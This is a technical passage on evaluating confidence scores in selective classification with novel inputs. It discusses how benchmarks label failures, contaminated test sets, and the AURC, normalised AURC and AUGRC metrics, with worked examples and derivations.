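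The classifier's accuracy still affects the novel-input columns, because a less accurate classifier makes fewer correct predictions while the number of novel inputs stays the same. For example, ConfidNet's classifier correctly classifies about 6,600 of the 9,000 familiar CIFAR-100 images. Adding 10,000 novel images from CIFAR-10 lowers its accuracy in that column to 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for dropout softmax.

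Dropout softmax's lead has shrunk from 2.2 points on familiar images to 0.8, and it falls to 0.5 with the 26,032 house numbers as the novel inputs. So accuracy does matter, but less when there are more novel images.

Removing the misclassified inputs can also change which method wins. In the earlier comparison, method A narrowly beat method B on pooled AUROC. Without the misclassified inputs, B wins by 0.92 to 0.90, and A's advantage would appear only in the column for familiar images.

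The published results contain a real case of this, though a very close one. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the highest logit has an AUROC of 86.8% in the novel-input column, and the softmax baseline has 86.4%. On familiar images alone, the baseline leads by 87.4% to 84.8%. Weighting these figures by the number of failures of each kind gives a pooled AUROC of about 86.6% for the baseline and 86.4% for the highest logit. (The two scores come from classifiers with slightly different accuracies, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

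The main objection to the removal rule is that a deployed system applies one threshold to both kinds of failure. Readers can calculate a pooled AUROC from the separate columns, as above, but not a pooled AURC, the benchmark's main measure. The error rate among accepted predictions depends on how many correct predictions, misclassified inputs and novel inputs pass the same threshold, and two separate AURC figures don't contain that information.

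### Pooling both failures in one test

Xia and Bouganis call their version of the task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The test set mixes familiar and novel inputs, and the task penalizes a method for accepting a misclassified or novel input but not for accepting a correct prediction. This is much the same task as unknown detection, but with an explicit mixture and explicit penalties. Xia and Bouganis also report results for each novel dataset separately, so readers can see whether a method's success comes from one unusual dataset.

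Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give a formal statement that makes the difference from the two older tasks clear. Each task has something to minimise and a limit $b$ on rejections:

| Task | Minimise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | $P_{\text{fam}}(\text{wrong, accepted})$ | $P_{\text{fam}}(\text{rejected}) \le b$ |
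| Novelty detection | $P_{\text{nov}}(\text{accepted})$ | $P_{\text{fam}}(\text{rejected}) \le b$ |
| Both together | $(1-c)\,P_{\text{fam}}(\text{wrong, accepted}) + c\,P_{\text{nov}}(\text{accepted})$ | $P_{\text{test}}(\text{rejected}) \le b$ |

Here $P_{\text{fam}}$ is a probability over familiar inputs, $P_{\text{nov}}$ over novel inputs and $P_{\text{test}}$ over the whole mixture. The user chooses $c$, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much accepting a novel input matters.

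Rejecting the half-hidden ape uses up part of the limit in all three tasks, but achieves nothing in novelty detection. If $c$ equals the novel share, the quantity to minimise is the share of all inputs that are failures and are accepted.

Neither group includes shifted inputs in its definition. Xia and Bouganis use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs whose classes don't overlap with the trained ones, and all their other inputs come from the training distribution. An evaluator who expects shifted inputs, such as blurred photographs or unseen breeds, has to decide how to label them.

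### Labels that depend on the deployed classifier

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose accepting an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and rejecting it otherwise. Some researchers have instead treated all shifted inputs as outliers to reject, and others have treated them all as familiar inputs to accept. Averly and Chao argue that both policies are wrong for most classifiers, which label some shifted inputs correctly and others incorrectly.

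They tested two classifiers that sort photographs into ImageNet classes. One was a standard network, ResNet50. The other was a version of CLIP, which had learned from a much more varied collection of images. The table shows how often each was right on four shifted test sets:

| Shifted test set | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (similar photographs, collected later) | 72.4% | 59.5% |
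| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-R (other styles) | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to be difficult) | 0.0% | 22.8% |

CLIP misclassifies 39% of the images in ImageNet-R, and ResNet50 misclassifies 64%. Accepting every image would let these failures through, while rejecting every image would discard the correct predictions, which are the majority with CLIP.

A benchmark that treats every shifted input as an outlier would also penalise the more robust classifier. Averly and Chao set the threshold of the softmax baseline to accept 95% of familiar images. The baseline then accepted 92% of ImageNet-R images when the classifier was CLIP and 72% when it was ResNet50. CLIP would therefore score worse on such a benchmark, even though it labels far more of these images correctly.

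The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because a classifier got them wrong with high confidence, which puts the softmax baseline at a disadvantage, at least for similar classifiers. ResNet50 gets none of the images right, so every image is a failure and the set can't be used to test whether a method accepts correct predictions.

FD-Shifts follows the same rule for shifted inputs. Applied to five of the ape and bear photographs, the designs give these failure labels:

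| Photograph | Kim and colleagues, and full pooling | FD-Shifts | Model-specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape, labelled "ape" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-hidden ape, labelled "bear" | 1 | 1, but not in the novel-input columns | 1 |
| Blurred ape, labelled "ape" | Not included | 0 | 0 |
| Ape of an unseen breed, labelled "bear" | Not included | 1 | 1 |
| Meerkat, labelled "bear" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averly and Chao report a method's results separately for each group, using a single threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions on familiar images. Because the groups share a threshold, readers can combine the acceptance rates for any mixture of inputs, which they can't do with the separate AURC figures in FD-Shifts. The drawback is that the results describe only one threshold.

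Averly and Chao compare only methods that don't change the classifier's predictions, so that the failure labels are the same for every method. They exclude ReAct, which limits the size of the network's activations, because it can affect the classifier's accuracy.

### Familiar objects in novel test sets

All these designs assume that the classifier can't be right about a novel input. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that most datasets then used as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers broke this assumption, because some of their images contained objects from ImageNet classes. Good detectors often recognised the familiar objects and gave these images high scores, which lowered the detectors' measured performance.

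Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly novel images show a trained class. A perfect detector would rank the other 900 below every familiar image but couldn't tell the 100 from the familiar images. Its outlier AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A worse detector that reacted to a difference in photographic style might get 0.97 on all 1,000 and appear better. *In or Out?* similarly concludes that contaminated test sets understate how well detectors work and unfairly penalise the stronger ones.

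FD-Shifts seems to have this problem in at least one column. Jaeger and colleagues used all 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet as novel inputs for their CIFAR-100 classifiers. But Kim and colleagues removed 42 Tiny ImageNet classes, about a fifth of the total, from their own benchmark because they overlapped with CIFAR-100. If a CIFAR-100 classifier correctly labels a school bus "bus", the image still counts as a failure, and a method that gives it a high confidence score does worse.

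### Clues from image processing

A novel dataset can also be too easy to detect for reasons unrelated to its classes. Many papers had used a shrunken version of the scene collection LSUN as novel inputs for CIFAR classifiers. Kim and colleagues point out that poor resizing had left artificial noise in these images, and that earlier researchers could detect the images with a simple measure of smoothness. Kim's team resized the originals properly to make LSUN-FIX.

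The Mahalanobis detector, a well-known distance-based score, had a published AUROC of 98.2% for telling CIFAR-100 from the old LSUN images. Kim and colleagues got 51.8% with CIFAR-40 and LSUN-FIX, barely better than guessing. Their test changed the familiar classes as well as the resizing, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

They found similar noise in Tiny ImageNet and resized that too. Jaeger and colleagues used a 32 × 32 version from another project's public code, so their Tiny ImageNet results may have the same flaw. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the noise would make novel images easier to detect, while the overlapping classes make them look harder to detect. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

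Near novel sets are safer in this respect. CIFAR-60 comes from the same collection as CIFAR-40 and was processed the same way, so a detector can't succeed just by separating images by their source.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

Novel inputs can also contaminate the familiar test set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a set of 655 novel images from ImageNet's own validation set, which researchers normally use to test ImageNet classifiers. These are only 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, but a classifier with 90% accuracy makes 5,000 errors on that set, so 655 doubtful images could matter.

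If one of these images shows none of the trained classes, its recorded label is wrong, and any prediction on it should count as a failure. The failure label is correctly set to 1 if the prediction differs from the recorded label. But if the two match, the image is counted as a correct prediction, and a method that rightly gives it low confidence gets a worse score.

These images are also unusually hard to detect. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, the best of 21 detectors accepted 65% of these. The lowest acceptance rates on three other carefully checked sets were between 12% and 19%. The images are probably hard to detect because they come from the same source as the familiar ones and resemble a trained class closely enough that someone gave them its label.

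Many images are ambiguous without being plainly mislabelled. Jaeger and colleagues looked at the images that were misclassified with the highest confidence and found that many had more than one reasonable label. One BREEDS image showed a bird in front of a monitor, and the classes included "equipment", which covers monitors. Another showed a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho, with "accessory" and "garment" as separate classes. Some of the sub-class-shifted CIFAR-100 images contained both fish and people.

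Such images have a disproportionate effect on the results because they are failures with very high confidence scores. They enter the accepted set at the strictest thresholds, when it contains few other predictions, and raise its error rate sharply. Looking through the highest-scoring failures by hand is a quick way to find them, and it also helps find familiar objects in the novel sets.

### Held-out classes that pretraining has already covered

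Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large collection of images. In FD-Shifts, one of the two types of classifier is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues trained it further on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and tested it with Tiny ImageNet as novel inputs. But every class in Tiny ImageNet comes from ImageNet, so the network had already learned to recognise these supposedly novel classes.

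The failure labels are still correct wherever the classes don't overlap, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no label for a teapot even if it saw teapots in pretraining. But a good result is harder to interpret, because the network may separate teapots from the CIFAR-10 classes easily only because it has already learned what they look like. It may do worse on something that was in neither set of training data.

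The published results can't show how large this effect is, because the other classifiers in FD-Shifts, which had no such pretraining, also have a different design and take smaller images. The same doubt applies to the CLIP classifiers that Averly and Chao tested, because their training images were so varied that they probably included most everyday objects.

Kim and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training their networks only on the familiar classes, except for the methods that also learn from the separate outlier images. An evaluator who has to use a pretrained network can check whether any novel classes appear in the pretraining data, if it is public, and report results for those classes separately. If the data isn't public, specialised images that are unlikely to have been in it, such as a hospital's unpublished scans, make a more convincing test than photographs of everyday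 objects.

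## Computing the risk-coverage curve and its area

Each threshold gives a coverage, which is the share of inputs accepted, and a selective risk, which is the share of accepted predictions that are failures. A threshold of 0.80 accepts three of the eight ape and bear photographs, and one of those three predictions is a failure, so coverage is 3/8 and selective risk is 1/3. Plotting selective risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve is the AURC, and a lower AURC is better.

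In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) trace the AURC to Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) and describe it as the most common measure in selective classification that covers all thresholds at once.

### The calculation step by step

1. Sort the predictions by confidence score, highest first.
2. Accept the top prediction, then the top two, and so on until all N are accepted.
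3. At each step, divide the number of failures accepted so far by the number of predictions accepted so far. This is the selective risk at that coverage.
4. Average the N selective risks.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write this as a formula, which assumes that no two predictions have the same score:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{(j)}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

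Here $y_{(j)}$ is the failure label of the prediction with the j-th highest score, and $R_k$ is the selective risk when the system accepts the $k$ highest-scoring predictions. The calculation treats confident misclassifications and confident predictions on novel inputs the same way.

The table compares two confidence scores on ten predictions, two of which are failures. The first score places the failures at ranks 1 and 10, and the second places them at ranks 5 and 6.

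| Accepted | Coverage | Selective risk, failures at 1 and 10 | Selective risk, failures at 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **Average (AURC)** | | **0.303** | **0.149** |

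Accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the pooled AUROC is 0.5 in both because a correct prediction scores higher than a failure in 8 of the 16 pairs. Yet one AURC is twice the other, and nearly all of the difference comes from the failure at rank 1.

### What one failure costs

A failure at rank $t^*$ has no effect until the system accepts $t^*$ predictions. From then on it is always in the accepted set, and it adds $1/t$ to the selective risk when the system accepts $t$ predictions. Traub and colleagues average these contributions over all the steps to get the failure's total weight in the AURC:

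$$w(t^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=t^*}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$$

For ten predictions the weights are:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2929 | 0.1929 | 0.1429 | 0.1096 | 0.0846 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 | 0.0100 |

The AURC is the sum of the failures' weights, so 0.2929 + 0.0100 gives 0.303 again, and 0.0846 + 0.0646 gives 0.149.

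A failure at rank 1 adds about three and a half times as much to the area under the curve as one at rank 5. It should add more, because the system accepts it at all ten steps and the failure at rank 5 at only six, but that would justify a ratio of only 10 to 6. The rest of the difference comes from dividing by the number of accepted predictions, which is very small at the strictest thresholds. For example, when the system accepts a single prediction and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100%.

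Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the same weight for an unlimited population of inputs. Let $G$ be a prediction's confidence rank, meaning the share of all predictions that score no higher than it does. If the system rejects the least confident share $u$, coverage is $1-u$, and a failure in the accepted set contributes in proportion to $1/(1-u)$. The failure stays in the accepted set until $u$ reaches $G$, so its weight is

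$$\int_0^G \frac{du}{1-u} = -\ln(1-G)$$

This agrees with the sum for a finite test set. Adding up $1/t$ from $t^*$ to $N$ gives roughly $\ln(N/t^*)$, and $t^*/N$ is roughly $1-G$. (The factor $1/N$ disappears because the population form averages over inputs instead of adding them up.)

The weight is 0 for the least confident prediction and 0.69 for the median one. It rises to 2.3 at the edge of the most confident 10%, 4.6 at the edge of the top 1% and 6.9 at the edge of the top 0.1%, with no upper limit. The weights average exactly 1, so Zhou and colleagues describe the AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate. Failures among the most confident 37% of predictions count for more than they do in the error rate, and all others count for less.

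These weights are large enough to change the results of published comparisons. FD-Shifts has 9,000 familiar test images for CIFAR-10, so a failure at rank 1 adds about 0.0011 to the AURC, or 1.1 after multiplying by 1,000 as in the ConfidNet comparison. ConfidNet and dropout softmax differed by only 0.09 on that scale. A single mislabelled image could reverse their order if one method ranked it first in every training run and the other ranked it near the middle. About three quarters of that image's weight would come from thresholds that accept less than 10% of the images, which few people would choose for a real system.

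Traub and colleagues found a case of this on CIFAR-10. They compared the score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier to produce its own score for abstaining, with a score based on how widely the class probabilities spread under Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and misclassification AUROC, but the dropout score had better AURC. They traced this result to a handful of very confident errors among the 446 that DeepGamblers made. The four highest-ranked errors, all within roughly the most confident 27% of predictions, each caused a visible peak in selective risk. They also found that the most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

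Luo and colleagues defend the steep weights by arguing that confident predictions stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises, so their correctness matters more. That is a good reason to give confident failures more weight, but it doesn't justify weights this steep. It equally supports weights proportional to the number of steps at which the system accepts a failure, which Traub and colleagues use in their alternative, AUGRC.

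### Accuracy and ranking in one number

All the weights are positive, so an extra failure always worsens the AURC if the order of the predictions stays the same. An extra failure can improve the AUROC, though. When the retrained classifier mislabelled the distant bear, the mistake improved the pooled AUROC but worsened the AURC from 0.289 to 0.350.

Jaeger and colleagues explain the difference by comparing AURC with average precision, with correct predictions as the positive class. Average precision only counts the steps at which the system accepts another correct prediction. If the ranking is perfect, all the correct predictions come first, and the failures after them don't affect the average. A classifier that is wrong half the time can therefore get the same perfect score as one that is wrong 5% of the time. AURC also counts the steps at which the system accepts a failure, so errors raise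 it even when the confidence score ranks them last.

That is the main reason FD-Shifts uses AURC, which is one sensible way to combine accuracy and ranking. AURC weights every coverage from 0 to 100% equally, but most of that range is irrelevant to a hospital that can send only a tenth of its scans to a radiologist. Jaeger and colleagues accept that for some uses it is better to examine a limited range of coverage or a single threshold.

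### The best attainable value

Even a perfect confidence score can't bring the AURC down to zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because the system accepts all of them at full coverage. Suppose a share $r$ of all inputs are failures and the score ranks every one of them last. Selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches $1-r$. Beyond that point, the accepted set at coverage $c$ contains every correct prediction, which is a share $(1-r)/c$ of it, and the rest are failures. The area is

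$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}} = \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

At the other extreme, a score that orders predictions at random has an expected selective risk of $r$ at every coverage, so its expected AURC is $r$.

| Failures | Best AURC | Random AURC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 25% | 0.034 | 0.250 | 0.216 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
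| 88% | 0.626 | 0.880 | 0.254 |

The best possible AURC is close to $r^2/2$ when the failure rate $r$ is low, but it is much larger when much of the test set is novel. In the CIFAR benchmark by Kim and colleagues, where 88% of the images are novel, the AURC would be about 0.63 even if the classifier labelled every familiar image correctly and the score ranked every novel image last. An AURC of 0.65 would therefore be very good on that test but very poor on a test with 5% failures.

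### Excess and normalised AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed subtracting the best attainable value, so that what remains would reflect only the quality of the ranking:

$$\text{Excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \left[\,r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)\,\right]$$

(The version printed in the appendix by Jaeger and colleagues leaves out the first $r$, and its two forms disagree about the sign of the logarithm term, so it is safer not to copy it.)

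Excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Traub and colleagues report that Galil and colleagues (2023) and Cattelan and Silva (2023) demonstrated this. The last column of the table, which gives the excess AURC of a random score, shows one reason. All four random scores are equally useless, but their excess AURC is 0.049 with 5% failures, 0.347 with 50% and 0.254 with 88%. Someone comparing two classifiers could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in ranking.

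Cattelan and Silva proposed a normalised AURC, which divides the excess by the distance between the best and the random value:

$$\text{Normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

A perfect ranking now gets 0 and a random one gets 1 on average, at any error rate. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, include a similar measure in their tests of text classifiers because raw AURC values depend on the dataset and the model and are hard to interpret on their own. Higher values are better on their scale, so readers should check the direction before comparing figures from different papers.

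Normalising doesn't change how AURC weights individual failures. In the ten-prediction example, the best possible AURC is 0.031, with the failures at ranks 9 and 10. (The logarithmic formula gives 0.021 because it assumes a large test set.) The normalised AURC is 1.61 with failures at ranks 1 and 10, much worse than random, and 0.70 with failures at ranks 5 and 6, better than random. Both orderings have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random scores. For a fixed classifier, $r$ is fixed, so AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC all rank confidence scores in the same order.

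Between classifiers, the order can change. These figures for the CIFAR-100 classifiers in FD-Shifts follow from the published averages:

| | ConfidNet | Dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| AURC × 1000 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| Excess AURC × 1000 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.147 | 0.161 |

Dropout softmax has the best AURC, but ConfidNet has the best excess AURC and normalised AURC because these two measures discount most or all of the benefit of making fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues reject excess AURC for this reason. They argue that it turns AURC back into a pure ranking measure, under which a method could again benefit from a less accurate classifier. Excess and normalised AURC still help explain why one system beats another, but AURC is better for choosing which system to use.

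### Tied scores, end points and trapezoids

Different programs can give different AURC values for the same predictions, mostly because of ties. Many predictions can have the same score, especially 0 or 1, and any threshold accepts or rejects them together.

Jaeger and colleagues found that public code by Geifman's group treated every prediction as a separate threshold, even when scores were tied. The result then depends on the arbitrary order in which the program lists the tied predictions. Suppose the two most confident of the ten predictions have the same score, one of them is a failure, and the other failure is at rank 10. The AURC is 0.303 if the program lists the tied failure first and 0.203 if it lists it second. Because the two predictions have the same score, any threshold that accepts one also accepts the other, which gives a selective risk of 1/2. Using 1/2 for both steps gives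 an AURC of 0.253 in either order.

Code by Corbière and colleagues, who developed ConfidNet, had a different fault. The curve had no proper end point at zero coverage, and the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach. If 40% of predictions tie for the highest score and 5% of those are failures, this leaves out an area of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A score that gave every prediction the same value would get a perfect AURC of 0. Jaeger and colleagues extend the curve to zero coverage by holding the risk at its value for the last real threshold, so this useless score gets an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate.

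They also join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the trapezoids underneath, whereas the step-by-step calculation above adds up rectangles. If there are no ties and the curve has its end point, using trapezoids changes the AURC by $(R_1 - r)/(2N)$. The ten-prediction values change from 0.303 and 0.149 to 0.343 and 0.139. With 9,000 images, the change is always less than 0.0001.

The choice of how to compute the area matters more when many predictions have tied scores. For example, a score might take only two values, with failures making up 20% of all predictions and all falling in the lower-scoring half. The trapezoid rule then gives an AURC of 0.05. The rectangles give 0.10, because every prediction in the lower half gets the selective risk at full coverage. Breaking the ties at random would give about 0.061 on average. None of these is simply wrong, because the system can't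 reach any coverage between 50% and 100%, but a comparison that mixed them would be meaningless.

The code in Jaeger and colleagues' appendix differs slightly from their description. For each group of ties, it records a point after removing one member, when it should record one only after removing all of them. It also adds the end point at zero coverage only if there are ties at the top of the ranking. Without ties, it leaves out the area below a coverage of $1/N$, and the example with failures at ranks 1 and 10 comes out at 0.243. These differences hardly matter on a test set of thousands of images with few ties, but anyone checking the code against a small example worked by hand will notice them.

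### Estimating AURC from a limited test set

The AURC of a test set estimates the AURC on the whole population of inputs. Zhou and colleagues studied how good this estimate is. Estimation is difficult because the population weight, $-\ln(1-G)$, depends on a prediction's rank among all possible inputs, and the evaluator only knows its rank in the sample.

The usual AURC estimates this weight by summing $1/t$ from $t^*$ to $N$. Zhou and colleagues show that this sum is the average value of $-\ln(1-G)$ for a prediction at that rank in a random sample, which gives the usual formula a sound statistical basis. They also consider a simpler estimate, $\ln\frac{N+1}{t^*}$, which is always lower. For the ten predictions, the simpler estimate gives an AURC of 0.249 with failures at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.139 with failures at ranks 5 and 6.

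Both estimates are biased. For a prediction with a given population rank, they tend to be slightly too high when its confidence is low and too low when it is high. The population weight has no upper limit, but the sum for the top prediction in a sample of 1,000 can't exceed about 7.5. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

The mean squared error of the usual weight is roughly

$$\frac{G}{N(1-G)+1}$$

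With 1,000 predictions, that is about 0.001 for the median prediction and about 0.5 at the edge of the most confident 0.1%. So the failures that influence the AURC most also have the least certain weights.

The estimated AURC still converges to the population value, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(N)/N}$. (In their abstract, the square root covers only the logarithm.) Going from 1,000 to 4,000 test inputs cuts this bound by about 45%, slightly less than the 50% expected for the error of an ordinary average.

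The bias results apply only to the weights, not the whole AURC. The weights and the failures both depend on the classifier's output, so the bias of their product is hard to calculate. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with image and text classifiers, splitting each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and comparing the AURC of the batches with that of the full set. Both estimates moved closer to the full value as the batches grew. Because the full test set is also a sample, this is stronger evidence that the estimates become consistent with each other than that they are accurate for the population.

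They also tested SELE, a score that Franc and colleagues (2023) had proposed as an approximation to AURC that is easier to optimise. Its weights rise linearly with confidence, and it stayed well below the AURC even on large batches. Franc and colleagues had claimed that twice the SELE score is never less than the AURC, but if only the most confident of five predictions is wrong, the AURC is 0.457 and twice the SELE score is 0.4.

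All of the theory assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the population of interest. A test set that pools familiar and novel inputs rarely meets that condition, because the evaluator chooses how many novel inputs to include and takes them from a few convenient datasets. More images from the same datasets would reduce the sampling error, but images of house numbers, for example, would still be no more representative of the inputs a deployed system will receive. Zhou and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

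Small samples are a particular problem when AURC is the training objective, because the program then ranks only the predictions in one batch. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers this way in batches of 128 and usually got better results than with cross-entropy alone. For one CIFAR-100 network, the AURC fell from 0.0665 to 0.0653. Luo and colleagues apply the same weights to language models that state their own confidence. They add the weight to the reward for a correct answer and subtract it for a wrong one. The formula assumes there are no ties, but ties are probably common here because a model is likely to state round numbers such as 90%.

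Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, object to the steepness of the weights, because the order among very confident predictions usually means little. Their training objective stops increasing the weight above a chosen confidence level. With the limit at the median, every prediction in the upper half gets a weight of 1.39. Their program also estimates ranks by counting scores in bins, which avoids sorting them. In the main text, they prove nothing new about the bias or convergence of AURC estimates. The objective is meant to improve calibration, so that predicted probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

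## Generalized risk and the AUGRC

AURC weights confident failures so heavily because selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is very small at strict thresholds. Traub and colleagues propose always dividing by the total number of test inputs instead. This gives the generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, and lower is better.

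At a threshold of 0.80, selective risk for the full set of eight ape and bear photographs was 1/3. Generalized risk is 1/8, because only one of the eight is both accepted and a failure.

### Two probabilities of failure

Selective risk is a conditional probability and generalized risk is a joint one:

$$\text{Selective risk} = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{accepted})$$

$$\text{Generalized risk} = P(\text{failure and accepted}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}$$

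Suppose a hospital tries two thresholds on 1,000 scans:

| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted failures | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Loose | 900 | 45 | 5% | 4.5% |

Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk is the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted at a fixed threshold, since it gives the probability that this patient's label is wrong. But someone comparing methods in general hasn't fixed a threshold, so any scan might still be accepted or rejected. They argue that the comparison should therefore measure how often silent failures occur among all scans.

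The selective risk averaged over the two thresholds is 12.5%. The two failures at the strict threshold contribute 10 points of this, while the 45 failures at the loose threshold contribute only 2.5. The average generalized risk is 2.35%, and each threshold contributes in proportion to its number of silent failures.

At any single coverage, selective risk and generalized risk rank systems in the same order, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. Their rankings can differ only after averaging over coverages. Generalized risk is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold, because it never falls as coverage rises and is zero for a system that rejects everything. This isn't a problem for the AUGRC, because it averages over the same range of coverages for every system.

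### Five requirements for a measure

Traub and colleagues list five things they want from a measure that covers all thresholds and judge the existing measures against them. In this table, AUROC<sub>f</sub> is their name for the AUROC between correct predictions and failures. It equals the pooled AUROC if the test set contains both kinds of failure.

| Requirement | AUGRC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUROC<sub>f</sub> | Log loss, Brier score |
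|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects both accuracy and ranking | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Improves if either one improves and the other stays fixed | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Measures ranking by distance from the best order, as AUROC does | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Works with any confidence score | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Works with other kinds of error than right or wrong | yes | partly | partly | no | no |

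Log loss and the Brier score compare predicted class probabilities with the true labels, so they can't evaluate other kinds of scores, such as those based on distances to the training data. They also depend on how well calibrated the probabilities are, which doesn't matter for ranking.

The last requirement matters for tasks such as outlining a tumour, where a prediction can be more or less wrong. For these tasks, the evaluator can replace the failure label with the size of the error. With plain failure labels, neither area can reflect that some mistakes are more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that this limit applies to every measure computed only from the ranked sequence of errors.

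AURC fails the second requirement only because Traub and colleagues measure ranking quality by AUROC<sub>f</sub>, and AURC can improve while AUROC<sub>f</sub> gets worse. AURC does respond to better ranking in the plain sense that it always improves when a failure swaps places with a correct prediction just below it. Any measure that always improves with AUROC<sub>f</sub> at a fixed accuracy has to rank scores in the same order as AUROC<sub>f</sub>. The second and third requirements therefore assume much of what someone who prefers AURC would dispute, namely that the penalty for a failure should grow evenly with its position.

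### Deriving the formula

The AUGRC depends on only two numbers, AUROC<sub>f</sub> and the accuracy over the whole test set. Novel inputs count as failures, so "accuracy" here means the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Traub and colleagues derive

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Their proof manipulates integrals, but drawing two inputs gives the same result more directly.

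1. Draw two test inputs at random, with replacement, and use the second one's score as the threshold. This amounts to picking a coverage at random, with all coverages equally likely.
2. The first input is a silent failure if it is a failure and scores higher than the second. Count a tie as half. The probability of this event is the AUGRC.
3. Suppose the second input is a correct prediction. The chance of drawing a failure and then a correct prediction is (1 − acc) × acc, and the failure scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC<sub>f</sub>. Multiplying these gives the first term.
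4. Suppose the second input is also a failure. The chance of drawing two failures is (1 − acc)², and by symmetry the first scores higher half the time. This gives the other term.

Traub and colleagues describe the AUGRC slightly differently, as the probability that two random inputs are both failures, or that one is a failure and scores higher than the other, which is a correct prediction. The probability of that event is actually twice the AUGRC, because the inputs can come in either order. With 80% accuracy and an AUROC<sub>f</sub> of 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, while the AUGRC is 0.10.

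The formula also gives the range of possible values. If a share $r$ of the inputs are failures, a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of $r^2/2$ and a random one $r/2$ on average:

| Failures | Best AUGRC | Random AUGRC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 25% | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 88% | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.053 |

The AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5, its value when every prediction is a failure. On a test with 88% novel inputs, such as the CIFAR benchmark by Kim and colleagues, it would range from 0.387 for a perfect ranking to 0.440 for a useless one, even if the classifier made no mistakes on familiar images. The AURC values for the same two rankings would differ by 0.254. A small difference in AUGRC can therefore mean a large difference in ranking quality, and readers need both end points to interpret it.

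Subtracting the best value from the AUGRC leaves only the first term, which is a rescaled 1 − AUROC<sub>f</sub>. Dividing by the range as well gives 2(1 − AUROC<sub>f</sub>). A normalised AUGRC would thus be AUROC<sub>f</sub> in another form, whereas the normalised AURC keeps AURC's steep weights.

### Trading accuracy against ranking

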